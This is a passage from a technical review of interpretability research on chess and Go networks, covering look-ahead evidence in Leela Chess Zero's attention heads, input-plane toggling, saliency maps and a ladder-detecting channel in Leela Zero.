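The comparison also reverses in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves have different target squares. Removing the other 4,095 weights then does more damage than removing the single one, and patching the whole head has much less effect than in the other puzzles. The evidence that L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's therefore comes from puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square, typically sacrifices.

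These tests all set weights to zero. Replacing the single weight with its average over comparable puzzles would show how much of the effect depends on the position.

### Heads that trace the consequences

Each of Leela's piece-movement heads has an attention map that follows the moves of a single kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network uses these heads partly to compute the consequences of possible moves, such as what the rook would do after moving to h4. By inspecting attention maps, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. These make up 78 of Leela's 360 heads.

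They then blocked the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, they set to zero the weights with which other squares read from h4 in the 29 rook heads. They kept only the connection between h4 and the rook's starting square, d4, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that there were consequences left to work out.

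The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The intervention removes 63 weights in each of up to 29 heads, which is much larger than cutting one weight, so the controls matter more. Blocking the same square in heads for other kinds of piece, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect.

The control with other kinds of piece is more informative than the random-square control. It shows that the target square isn't important to every head that reads it. The random-square control is easier to pass, because the patching experiment had already shown that most squares matter little. A harder test would block the most important square that has no part in the best line.

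The experiment by Jenner and colleagues supports the claim that the choice of the first move depends on information these heads take from the third move's target square. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the heads exist only for look-ahead. The heads probably also do many simpler jobs, such as finding which squares a rook currently attacks.

A probe provides supporting evidence. Given the first move's target, it predicted the third move's target from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy after layer 12, while probes on an untrained copy reached only 15%. Its formula is modelled on how L12H12 compares queries with keys. The accuracy is high partly because the filtering left only puzzles that Leela solves and whose continuation is predictable.

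The probe doesn't show that Leela uses the decoded information. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that other changes can do similar damage. The researchers also had no result in which adding a direction changed the move Leela planned. Most of the causal evidence therefore comes from the interventions on squares and heads.

### Different heads for different puzzles

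Cruz examined more closely how the head results depend on the kind of puzzle. He labels each puzzle by its target squares, numbered in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice, with targets g6, g6 and h4, belongs to set 112. In set 122, the player's second move lands on the opponent's target square, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. In set 123, all three targets differ.

Patching each head in turn gave different results for different sets:

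| Puzzle sets | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 |
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 and 123 | none |
| 11223 and 11233 | L12H12, and to a lesser extent L13H3 |
| 11234 | L12H12, L13H3 and L12H17 |
| 11222 and 12223 | L12H17, but hardly L12H12 |
| 12233 and 12234 | none |

The largest average effect for the three-move puzzles was 0.73 in log odds, for L12H12 in set 112. L12H12 seems to matter more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that don't.

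The ranking of heads in a sweep thus depends on the mix of puzzles. L12H12 comes first in Jenner and colleagues' sweep partly because most of their puzzles begin with two moves to the same square. A different mix could change the ranking without any change to the network.

L12H12 does more than link the third move to the first. Cruz removed single weights and found that, in some longer puzzles, the head also carries information from the fifth move's target to the first's or the third's. In a few seven-move sets, it carries a little from the seventh move's target to the first's.

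Cruz proposes one rule for most of these cases. If three consecutive moves have targets A, A and C, the head carries information from C back to A or to the first move's target. The effect is weaker for the pattern A, B, C and absent for A, C, C. Whether the pattern occurs at the start of the line or two moves later does not seem to matter. If the pattern occurs twice, as in 11223, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

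On this account, L12H12 may still have a single function, defined by a pattern of squares rather than by move number. That function isn't unique to L12H12, since L12H17 and L13H3 also seem to carry information back from later moves. Testing one head at a time could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

The rule has exceptions. In set 12334, the link runs from the third move to the first, but the rule predicts one from the fifth. In set 12344, the expected link from the third move is missing. Cruz also derived the rule from the same puzzles he uses to support it, so it needs to be tested on puzzles set aside in advance.

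The results for L11H10 and L11H13 show that a head can matter in a patching test without having an obvious role. Cutting individual weights in these heads revealed at most minor links between the squares of the line. In set 12223, by contrast, Cruz finds a link in L12H12 from the fifth move's target square to the third's, although patching the whole head hardly changes the choice of move.

### How far ahead, and how many lines

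Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to the seventh move of a line. He counts both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth, including the current one. The evidence for the fifth move is much stronger than for the seventh. Patching the fifth move's target has a clear effect in several sets, especially 11223, while the effects for the seventh are small and vary a lot between sets. In set 1123456, a probe for the seventh move's target does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

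The filter for the seven-move puzzles was also looser, because there were so few of them. It allowed Little Demon 2 to give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it required Leela to favour only the first three moves of the line. Some of these puzzles may therefore require less look-ahead, and Leela may not predict the recorded seventh move. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

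Jenner and colleagues examined only one line at a time, so they could not show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B. Leela had to give each line's first move a probability of at least 30%, and every later move in either line at least 70%. These and several other conditions reduced about four million puzzles to 609.

Patching the third move's target in line B often increased the odds of the first move in line A, and vice versa. We would expect this if Leela used information about both continuations, but it doesn't require a step that compares them, because the softmax makes moves compete anyway. If two moves have equal logits and share all the probability, lowering B's logit by 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 73% without changing how the network evaluates A. The result is stronger evidence that Leela represents the two lines in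 parallel than that it compares them.

Jenner described a related but unpublished test to Filan. In puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, intervening on one starting move left the win estimate high, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as happens with a redundant pair of heads. The estimate behaved as if either attack were enough to win. The researchers tried this only on a few puzzles they had set up themselves and did not find an easy way to test it systematically.

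### Normalisation after every addition

All these interventions pass through Leela's layer normalisation, which follows every addition to the residual stream. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, write the attention step of a layer as

$$h' = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h + \text{Attention}(h)\big), \qquad \alpha = (2 \times 15)^{1/4} \approx 2.34.$$

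The MLP step has the same form. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In most modern transformers, the normalised copy goes only into the attention or MLP step, and the stream remains a plain sum.

This matters for ablation because silencing a head can change entries that the head didn't write to. Suppose the scaled stream is (2, −2, 0, 0) and a head adds (0, 0, 4, −4). Their sum, (2, −2, 4, −4), has a standard deviation of about 3.16. Ignoring the learned scales and biases, normalisation turns it into (0.63, −0.63, 1.26, −1.26). With the head silenced, the standard deviation is only 1.41, and the normalised stream is (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). The first two entries are more than twice as large as they were with the head active.

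Silencing a head causes the measured effect, but not all of that effect comes from losing the head's information. Jenner and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing interventions within the same network. Cutting one weight will often change the scale less than removing a whole head, though confirming this would require a controlled test.

Normalisation also makes it harder to calculate a head's direct contribution to a move's logit. The head's output passes through every later normalisation, each of which divides by a number that depends on the position and the square. The same output from L12H12 can therefore affect the logit more in one puzzle than in another. One way to measure how much this rescaling contributes to an ablation's effect is to repeat the ablation with the averages and standard deviations fixed at their values from the intact run, then compare the two results.

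Sandmann and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked which move Leela would choose after each layer. Their method is a version of the logit lens, which feeds intermediate activations to a network's output module. They set the outputs of all attention and MLP steps after a chosen layer to zero, but kept the later normalisations and recalculated their averages and standard deviations. They also removed the normalisations' learned biases. For these tests they used the original network with its history input, to avoid any side effects of the retraining.

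They let the resulting policies play 200 games against one another in every pairing:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 354 |
| Layer 0 | 614 |
| Layer 4 | 907 |
| Layer 8 | 1027 |
| Layer 11 | 1121 |
| Layer 12 | 1361 |
| Layer 13 | 1731 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2264 |

The policy gets steadily stronger from layer to layer, but its top-ranked move often changes. The correct solution to a puzzle may rank first in one layer and lower in a later one. The ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, when the agreement rises sharply. In the GPT-2 language models, the agreement rises almost steadily across layers. Leela's middle layers are almost as certain as the last ones, but they often rank other moves first.

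Sandmann and colleagues connect the late jump with L12H12, which would bring information about future moves to squares where the policy head can use it. The timing fits, but the connection is only a correlation. They could test it by removing L12H12's key attention weight and checking whether the jump shrinks in the puzzles that depend on it.

The patching results also suggest caution in reading the table. In layers 10 and 11, the target square of the third move already contains information that will decide the first move, but the policy head can't use it yet because it scores the first move from other squares. The logit lens shows only what the policy head can use at each stage, so a rating of 1121 after layer 11 doesn't mean that Leela has computed only as much as a player of that strength.

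### Look-ahead or remembered patterns

The main objection to the look-ahead studies comes from p.b. (2024), who accepts their measurements but disputes the interpretation. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Leela may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the black king is trapped and a white rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop can return to h6 and block the rook.

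A network that relied on a memorised pattern would also need information about h4, because the pattern fails if the rook cannot safely go there. Patching h4 or cutting the link from h4 to g6 would therefore disrupt the pattern as well as a simulated sequence of moves. These interventions can show that information about a future square affects the choice, but not how the network computed it. Testing unfamiliar positions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general procedure should still work there but a memorised pattern may not.

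To look for such a difference, p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are less like normal games. Filtering 193,704 problems for ordinary rules and exactly one winning first move left 1,895. Leela chose the winning move in just over half of these. p.b. reasoned that if Leela did so by calculating the win, deep mates should be harder for it than short ones, and its win estimate should rise when it finds the solution.

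Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the problems it solved and 30% in those it failed, although White could win all of them. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell towards zero even when Leela chose the right move.

Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which could have found the first move partly by luck because the move looked natural. His own puzzles excluded moves that a weak network could find, so a correct answer to one was better evidence that Leela had detected the tactic. He predicted that Little Demon 2 would assign substantial probability to many of p.b.'s solutions, and that Leela would often miss later moves after finding the first. Both predictions are easy to check on the same 1,895 problems.

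The win estimates are good evidence that Leela can choose the right move without evaluating it as winning. They don't show that this happens in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, where patching the third move's target and cutting the weight in L12H12 also lowered Leela's estimated chance of winning, so the estimate depends on information about the later move. The result about depth is weaker evidence against calculation. As p.b. points out, short problems may have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make original.

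The luck explanation also weakens the look-ahead account. If Leela can find difficult first moves from their appearance, its overall strength is little evidence of how often it looks ahead. Jenner accepted that look-ahead may account for only a small part of that strength, and thought most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. p.b. allowed that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

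Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues use the term to mean that the network represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the current one, and their interventions support this for many of the filtered puzzles. Search, for p.b., is a general procedure that works through possible moves and evaluates the results, even in unfamiliar combinations. The experiments do not establish that Leela has such a procedure, and Cruz says he can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

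p.b. suggested a training experiment that might separate the two. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but one tactical pattern would be missing from its examples of mate prediction. If the network followed its own moves to the end of the line, it should still predict the mate. Jenner expected a narrow pattern to transfer in any case, because the two outputs would share most of the network. A successful prediction would then be hard to interpret, so the experiment would need a broad class of patterns and two outputs that share less of their computation.

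## Switching input planes on and off

Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to help choose altered positions that differ from the originals by one piece. A researcher can also change a feature that isn't a piece, such as a castling right, by editing a single input plane. The researcher runs the same network on two inputs that differ only in that plane and compares the outputs. Because the weights stay the same, the edited plane must cause any difference. The result is much easier to interpret if the edited input still describes a position that could occur in a game, but many of Leela's planes cannot change alone without contradicting others.

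### Leela's 112 planes

In the numbering of lczerolens, a Python library for studying Leela's networks, the planes are as follows. A half-move is one player's turn.

| Planes | Content | Changed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | current pieces, one plane for each type and side | usually contradicts the earlier boards |
| 12 | 1 everywhere if the current position has occurred before | sometimes possible |
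| 13–103 | the same 13 planes for each of the seven previous boards | usually contradicts the neighbouring boards |
| 104–107 | castling rights: own queenside and kingside, then the opponent's | often possible to remove, seldom to add |
| 108 | 1 everywhere if Black is to move | nearly always possible |
| 109 | half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | possible within limits |
| 110 | 0 everywhere | never varies in training |
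| 111 | 1 everywhere | never varies in training |

Plane 109 holds the counter for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The counter includes both sides' moves, so it is at 100 at that point.

Leela's encoder, like AlphaZero's, turns the board to face the player to move, as a reply in the forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) confirms. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, notes that two similar boards can therefore have quite different encodings for White and Black. Two positions a half-move apart thus differ by more than a small change of input, even though only one piece has moved.

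The plane of ones can help a convolutional network find the edge of the board. Convolutions treat everything beyond the edge as zeros, so the border is visible in a plane of ones but not in a plane of zeros. This caused a slight problem in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go. Its single colour plane held ones for Black and zeros for White, so only Black's positions had a marked edge. Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of that program (and a different network from Leela Chess Zero), added a second colour plane to remove the asymmetry. Toggling the colour plane in the original design would have changed both the player's colour and whether the edge was marked.

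Plane numbers do not mean the same thing in every network. According to Leela Chess Zero's developer documentation, a network's input format defines what the 112 planes contain, and the project's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a format that allows the encoder to flip and rotate the board. Another project's encoder, *ChessLC0 / encoding_simple.py*, has 112 channels in the same arrangement but leaves the repetition and fifty-move planes blank. For a network trained on its output, raising the fifty-move counter would be as far outside the training data as switching on plane 110.

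### Which toggles leave a possible position

Plane 108 is the cleanest plane to toggle. Because the encoder orients the board towards the player to move, switching this plane produces exactly the input for the same position with all colours reversed. Reversing the colours does not change which moves are good, so the policy should not change. If it does, the network has learned some association with colour, perhaps from the openings in its training games. Some positions, mostly very early ones, cannot occur with the colours reversed. The starting position, for example, can never occur with Black to move.

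Removing a castling right usually leaves a possible position, because the king or rook could have moved earlier and come back. But in the first few moves, the history planes may show that neither piece has moved. Adding a right is harder, since the king and rook must stand on their home squares in all eight boards. The researcher also has to update the list of legal moves. If castling had a probability of 40% and another move 30%, removing castling from the list raises the other move to 50% even if its logit stays the same, because the softmax divides the probability among fewer moves.

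The board history limits the values the fifty-move counter can take. If the seven previous boards show a capture three half-moves ago, the counter must be lower than 7. If they show no capture or pawn move, it must be at least 7. The plane holds the count, so writing a 1 into it does not switch it "on" the way it does for a castling right.

A repetition mark (plane 12) depends on both the previous boards and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move (plane 109). Positions that repeat have the same player to move, so they are an even number of half-moves apart. If none of the seven previous boards matches the current one, the earlier occurrence must be at least eight half-moves old, with no capture or pawn move since. Switching on plane 12 then gives an input that could occur in a game only if plane 109 holds 8 or more.

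Changing one piece plane almost always requires changing others. If a knight disappears from the current board but remains on the previous one, the input describes a knight that vanished without a capture. A researcher who removes a piece, or moves a king or queen to break up a fork, therefore needs to edit the earlier boards too, or use a network without history. Replacing a bishop with a knight also takes two edits, because switching on the square in the knight plane without clearing it in the bishop plane puts two pieces on one square.

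Some facts about the current position, such as whether a pawn can capture en passant, have no plane in Leela's standard input. En passant is legal only right after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares to land beside the capturing pawn, so the network can infer it only by comparing the current board with the previous one. Clearing the history planes therefore also removes information about which moves are legal in the current position.

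Planes 110 and 111 never vary. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes all 112 planes entering the first layer together in the convolutional versions. The layer multiplies each input by a weight, and training adjusts that weight in proportion to the input. Plane 110 always holds 0, so the adjustment is always 0 and training never corrects its weights. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training procedure shrinks all weights. Switching on plane 110 would measure the effect of these uncorrected weights. Plane 111 does influence the output, but only as a constant, and switching it off shows how the network responds to an input unlike any it trained on.

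Intermediate values can be just as unfamiliar to a network. Leela Zero's colour planes also show which player receives komi, the 7.5 points that compensate White for moving second. In training they hold only 0 or 1, but people have entered fractions to imitate a smaller komi. One Go programmer recalls that many versions of the network gave fairly reasonable answers, while some of the later and larger ones behaved nonsensically. Maia-3's rating input is safer to vary because its training data includes players of many strengths.

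### A worked example: the fifty-move counter

The example below is illustrative. The rules of chess determine the right answers, but the network's outputs are invented.

White has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king. An endgame table lists the result of every such position and the number of moves to mate with best play. Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, used tables of this kind to analyse Leela's play in endgames. Suppose that in position A, the table gives mate in 30 moves. White moves 30 times and Black 29 times, which makes 59 half-moves. White has no pawns and Black has nothing to capture, so White cannot reset the counter. If it stands at $c$, mate arrives at $c + 59$, and White wins only if

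$$c + 59 \le 100, \quad \text{or} \quad c \le 41.$$

The correct evaluation therefore changes from a win to a draw when the counter rises from 41 to 42. In position B, with the same pieces, the table gives mate in 5 moves, or 9 half-moves, so White wins as long as $c \le 91$.

The experiment would go as follows:

1. Give each position a history of seven earlier boards that contains no captures, no pawn moves and no repetitions.
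2. Set plane 109 to 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and also to the values on either side of each threshold.
3. Run the network once for each value and record its probability of a win.
4. Compare the two curves with the thresholds from the table.

If the network applied the rule exactly, the curve for A would drop at 42 and the curve for B at 92. If it had only learned that high counters often precede draws, both curves would decline in much the same way. Two values of the counter are enough to tell these cases apart:

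| Probability of a win | Counter at 10 | Counter at 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A, mate in 30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Position B, mate in 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

At a counter of 10, the two positions already differ by 0.08, and the plane does not cause this difference. In B, the higher counter lowers the probability by 0.03 although White still wins. This is the plane's general effect. The remaining 0.57 in A occurs because the counter is high and the mate is distant.

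As with head sweeps, the choice of scale affects how sensitive A and B appear. If the probability had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50 in A and from 0.98 to 0.88 in B, the fall in A would be four times as large in probability (0.40 against 0.10) but almost the same in log odds (2.20 against 1.90).

Raising the counter from 10 to 40 should change nothing in A, because White wins either way. A researcher who tested only these values might conclude that the network ignores plane 109, when it may use the plane correctly. Most middlegames would give the same misleading result, because a pawn move or capture is usually available. The researcher needs to test some positions in which the plane changes the right answer before treating a lack of effect as evidence that the network ignores it.

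### What happens when the history is missing

Most experience with toggling Leela's input planes concerns the history planes, which encode earlier board positions. These planes can affect the policy a great deal, even though in theory earlier positions affect which moves are best only through repetitions and en passant captures.

Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, noticed this when his own program sent Leela bare positions without the preceding moves. In one opening, Leela (as White) advanced a pawn to d5, which allowed a black bishop to pin and win the white queen from b4. When the same network received the full game, it saw the danger and castled. Cooke then looked at how much probability the policy gave the bishop move after White's mistake, for three different black moves just before it:

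| Black's previous move | Does it protect b4? | Bishop to b4, with history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | yes | 19.3% | 0.31% |
| Pawn to a5 | yes | 18.4% | 0.74% |
| Knight to g6 | no | 0.06% | 0.12% |

In the first case, the history makes the move about 62 times as likely. Cooke suggests that Leela uses the earlier boards to detect which squares a player has just protected, and favours moves to those squares. The third case is a useful control because the history halves the move's probability there, which shows that it doesn't make the bishop move more likely in every position.

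Still, all three positions come from one opening, and the control differs from the other two in whether the bishop move is good. Comparing a full history with an empty one also cannot show that the effect depends on *recent* protection. The history might help Leela detect the tactic in some other way, or removing the history might disrupt the network generally.

A better test would use two histories that could both occur in a game and lead to the same position. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 and 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nf6 3.Nf3 Nc6 end with identical boards, the same castling rights and the counter at 4. Only the earlier boards differ. To test Cooke's idea, one could compare a history in which the knight reaches c6 on Black's most recent move with one in which it arrives several moves earlier. If he is right, the bishop move should be more likely when the knight has just arrived.

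A network has a good reason to learn such a dependence. Hoffmann asked in *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* why engines encode past moves at all, and a reply quoted David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo. Wu explained that training games come from a search much stronger than the network, so the recent moves are evidence of what that search considered good. In his example, a hallway has a lever at each end, one good and one bad. A network that cannot evaluate the levers has no reason to prefer either direction from the middle tile. But if a strong search has just moved left, it probably found that the left lever was the good one, and the network should continue left. On this account, the history planes carry information about the quality of moves that may be too complicated for the network to extract from the current board.

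Leela's developers also found that evaluations are worse when a game starts from a position without a history. They proposed filling the missing boards with copies, and judged this a significant improvement for such positions. The change made the policy slightly flatter at the normal start of a game, but the developers expected minimal harm from this.

Either filling can itself affect the network's output. If a network was trained with unfilled histories, its training data has empty boards only in the first few moves of a game, so an endgame with seven empty boards combines features that never appeared together in training. Seven copies of the current board describe several turns in which nobody moved. lczerolens offers four options: the real history, the real history with its oldest board repeated to fill any gap, copies of the current board, and zeros. Two studies of the same network could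 therefore get different results because they used different options. Before retraining Leela, Jenner and colleagues found that the choice usually matters little but occasionally changes the output a lot.

### Retraining without a plane

One reply to Cooke objected that the comparison was unfair because Leela had always trained with the history and had learned to rely on it. A fair comparison, in this view, would require training a second network without history from the start.

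Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) trained a network without history in *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level*. In crazyhouse, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Their program, CrazyAra, takes 34 planes that describe only the current position. One marks the square for an en passant capture, which the network can't infer without past moves. Their reasons for leaving out history included smaller inputs, less overfitting, and the same evaluation for a position whichever way the game reached it. They also wanted to analyse single positions without adding dummy boards, which can distort the predictions. The drawback they name is losing an "attention mechanism", meaning the hint that past moves give about where to look. CrazyAra nevertheless beat the 2017 crazyhouse world champion by four games to one.

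This success shows that a strong network can do without history, but not whether Leela uses it. Toggling measures how one trained network depends on a plane, while retraining measures whether another network could learn to manage without it. A small example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose planes P and Q always hold the same value, and a network adds 1 to a move's logit for each of them, so that the logit is 2 when both are on:

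- Switching off P lowers the logit from 2 to 1, so the network depends on P.
- A network retrained without P can add 2 for Q instead, and loses nothing.
- If the first network had ignored P and added 2 for Q, switching off P would have no effect, although P carries exactly the information that the network uses.

Leela's input planes contain overlapping information. A king on g1 rules out a right to castle, the history partly determines the fifty-move counter, and a piece that hasn't moved appears in eight planes. Toggling only one copy can therefore understate how much the network relies on the information. It can also overstate that reliance, because the contradiction between the copies may itself disturb the output. Changing all copies together avoids both problems, provided the result is a possible position.

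The two methods can also give different results when a plane helps mainly during training. Hints from past moves might speed up learning, but the finished network could then recognise the same patterns from the current board. In that case, retraining without the hints would slow progress, while toggling them in the finished network would have little effect.

Jenner and colleagues trained Leela further to play without the history planes, and the network lost no strength. Leela's strength therefore does not seem to require those planes, but this result does not show how the original network used them.

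### Removing pieces

A researcher may want to know which pieces a move depends on, rather than whether it depends on a rule such as castling. The obvious method is to remove each piece in turn and colour its square by how much the removal matters, which produces a saliency map.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) show in *Explain Your Move* that which pieces appear important depends on the measure. In their example, the chess engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. Removing White's queen, which has no part in the trap, makes White's prospects worse after every move. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move stronger. A measure that records any change in the evaluation or the policy marks both pieces as important.

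Their method, SARFA, starts from $Q(s,a)$, the engine's expected result for move $a$ in position $s$. It compares only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. A softmax over the $Q$ values gives the relative merit $P$ of the move that needs explaining, and $\Delta p$ is the fall in $P$ when the piece disappears. A second softmax covers only the other moves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if two distributions are identical, measures how much the removal rearranges these other moves. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

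$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose the bishop move and two alternatives have $Q$ values of 2, 1 and 0, so that the bishop move has $P = 0.67$. Three invented removals then give:

| Removed piece | New $Q$ values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight on a4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn on c6 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

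The formula gives the queen a score of zero because removing it affects all moves equally. With these numbers, though, the pawn scores nearly as high as the knight. Removing the pawn improves a move that was already the best alternative, so the proportions among the other moves hardly change and $K$ stays high. SARFA gives the pawn a low score only if removing it changes those proportions more.

Puri and colleagues showed fifteen puzzles to forty players rated 1600 to 2000, with a map from one of three methods or with no map:

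| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The maps from both older methods seem to have done more harm than good. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as slightly better than none, but these figures contradict that. SARFA's maps also agreed best with the pieces that three strong players marked as important in 100 puzzles. But both tests measure whether a map fits or helps human understanding. In Kadem and Zheng's terms for attention maps, the tests support a map's plausibility more than its faithfulness to the engine.

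### Hypotheses or explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used such maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims and gave additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three.

Atrey and colleagues' main example is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When an agent has opened a tunnel through the wall, saliency maps often highlight it, and researchers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow a tunnel to a new place. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in another test they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The same saliency pattern did not appear around the moved tunnel in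 either test. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing the state of the game.

They also sort interventions by what they change, and the categories fit chess well:

- A distortion changes the input without changing the game. Switching off Leela's plane of ones is an example.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game but keeps the concept under study. When neither side can castle, mirroring a chess position from left to right preserves every threat and every good move.
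- A "fat-hand" intervention changes the intended property and others along with it. Removing a queen to test whether it protects a square also changes the material balance, the safety of both kings and most of the good moves.

Removing a chess piece is nearly always a fat-handed intervention, one that changes several things at once, so a saliency map is best followed by a narrower test. In Puri and colleagues' example, the map suggests that the bishop move depends on the knight because the knight protects b6. If that is right, moving the knight to a square where it no longer protects b6 should make the bishop move worse, and replacing it with another piece that protects b6 should leave the move strong. If the bishop move depended only on material, moving the knight should not make it worse, since the knight would still be on the board.

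In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) share the concern that removing even one piece can completely change a position. They instead train a chess network that receives only the pieces it needs. A second network, the masker, takes the position as input and assigns a probability to every square in each of the twelve current piece planes. A random draw with these probabilities determines which entries reach the chess network, and a penalty on the probabilities trains the masker to hide as much as possible. The two networks train together to reproduce the policy of an existing chess network.

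The masker guarantees that the chess network cannot use a hidden piece, which the maps in Puri and colleagues' study cannot do. But the masks show which pieces the network needs to see, and a piece can matter for the move even if the network does not need to see it. In a mate-in-one puzzle, for example, the masker gave the black king a low importance, although the king is the piece under attack. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the network could guess where the king was, since a king and rook often stand together in that corner after castling. When they moved the king to a more unusual square, its importance rose.

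The masker could also pass on information through its choice of what to hide. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the training seems to encourage somewhat adversarial representations and may obscure information rather than remove it. The masks also describe a newly trained copy and, as with CrazyAra, how one network works with less information does not show how another uses the full input.

### From a changed input to a component

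Toggling an input plane gives an ideal pair of inputs for activation patching, because the two runs differ in a single, known way. Research on ladders in Leela Zero used such pairs to trace a judgement to a small part of a convolutional network. Changing the input alone does not locate an effect inside the network.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly leaves the group with only one such point, and the defender extends the group by one stone each time. The stones form a staircase across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The ladder breaker may be far from where the ladder starts, so the attacker's first move can depend on a stone in a distant part of the board.

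The researchers generated 50 pairs of boards. Every board contained the start of a ladder, and the two boards in each pair differed only in whether a breaker was present. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 without a breaker (a typical probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%). Changing only the input was enough to show that the network responds to breakers.

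To find the responsible part, they ran the network on the board without a breaker and inserted activations from the board with one. They expressed the effect as a share of the full difference:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

An effect of 0% means the patch changes nothing, and 100% means it has the same effect as adding the stone. Leela Zero consists of 40 convolutional blocks and has no attention heads, so the researchers instead patched its 256 activation channels, each a grid the size of the board.

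Patching channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect. On average, this would lower the move's typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Patching the next most important channel in the same way produced only 15.7% of the full effect. The patch to channel 118 changes just 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers.

The judgement's location in the first five blocks also fits the architecture. Each block contains two convolutions that each cover one point in every direction, so information can travel at most two points per block. In one of the example boards, information about the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the point where the attacker plays, and the judgement forms about as early as it can.

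The researchers also moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder. The policy changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel therefore responds to a potential breaker even when there is no ladder to break. Some other part of the network must detect the ladder and combine that with the information about the breaker.

The result covers only ladders that run in one of four directions, though each of the other directions appears to have its own similar channel. The boards were artificial and used only two starting lengths, because the network performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders. The computation that produces the signal in channel 118 is also more spread out than the signal itself. The researchers identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, and together these recovered only 31.5% of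 the full effect.

KataGo would allow a different experiment, because its input includes some facts about ladders. A researcher could switch off the mark for a working ladder while leaving all the stones in place, so that the mark and the stones disagreed. If the policy followed the mark, KataGo would be relying on the ladder information it was given. If it followed the stones instead, the network would have to contain its own way of reading ladders. Patching between the runs with and without the mark could then show where in the network the mark influences the choice of move.

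## One head tested three ways: knight forks in Maia-3

In forum posts from the summer of 2026, Litman combined attention maps, board edits and head silencing to find out where Maia-3 computes a knight fork. One head first looked like a fork detector, but as he added tests, he came to interpret it as mostly suppressing aimless knight moves.

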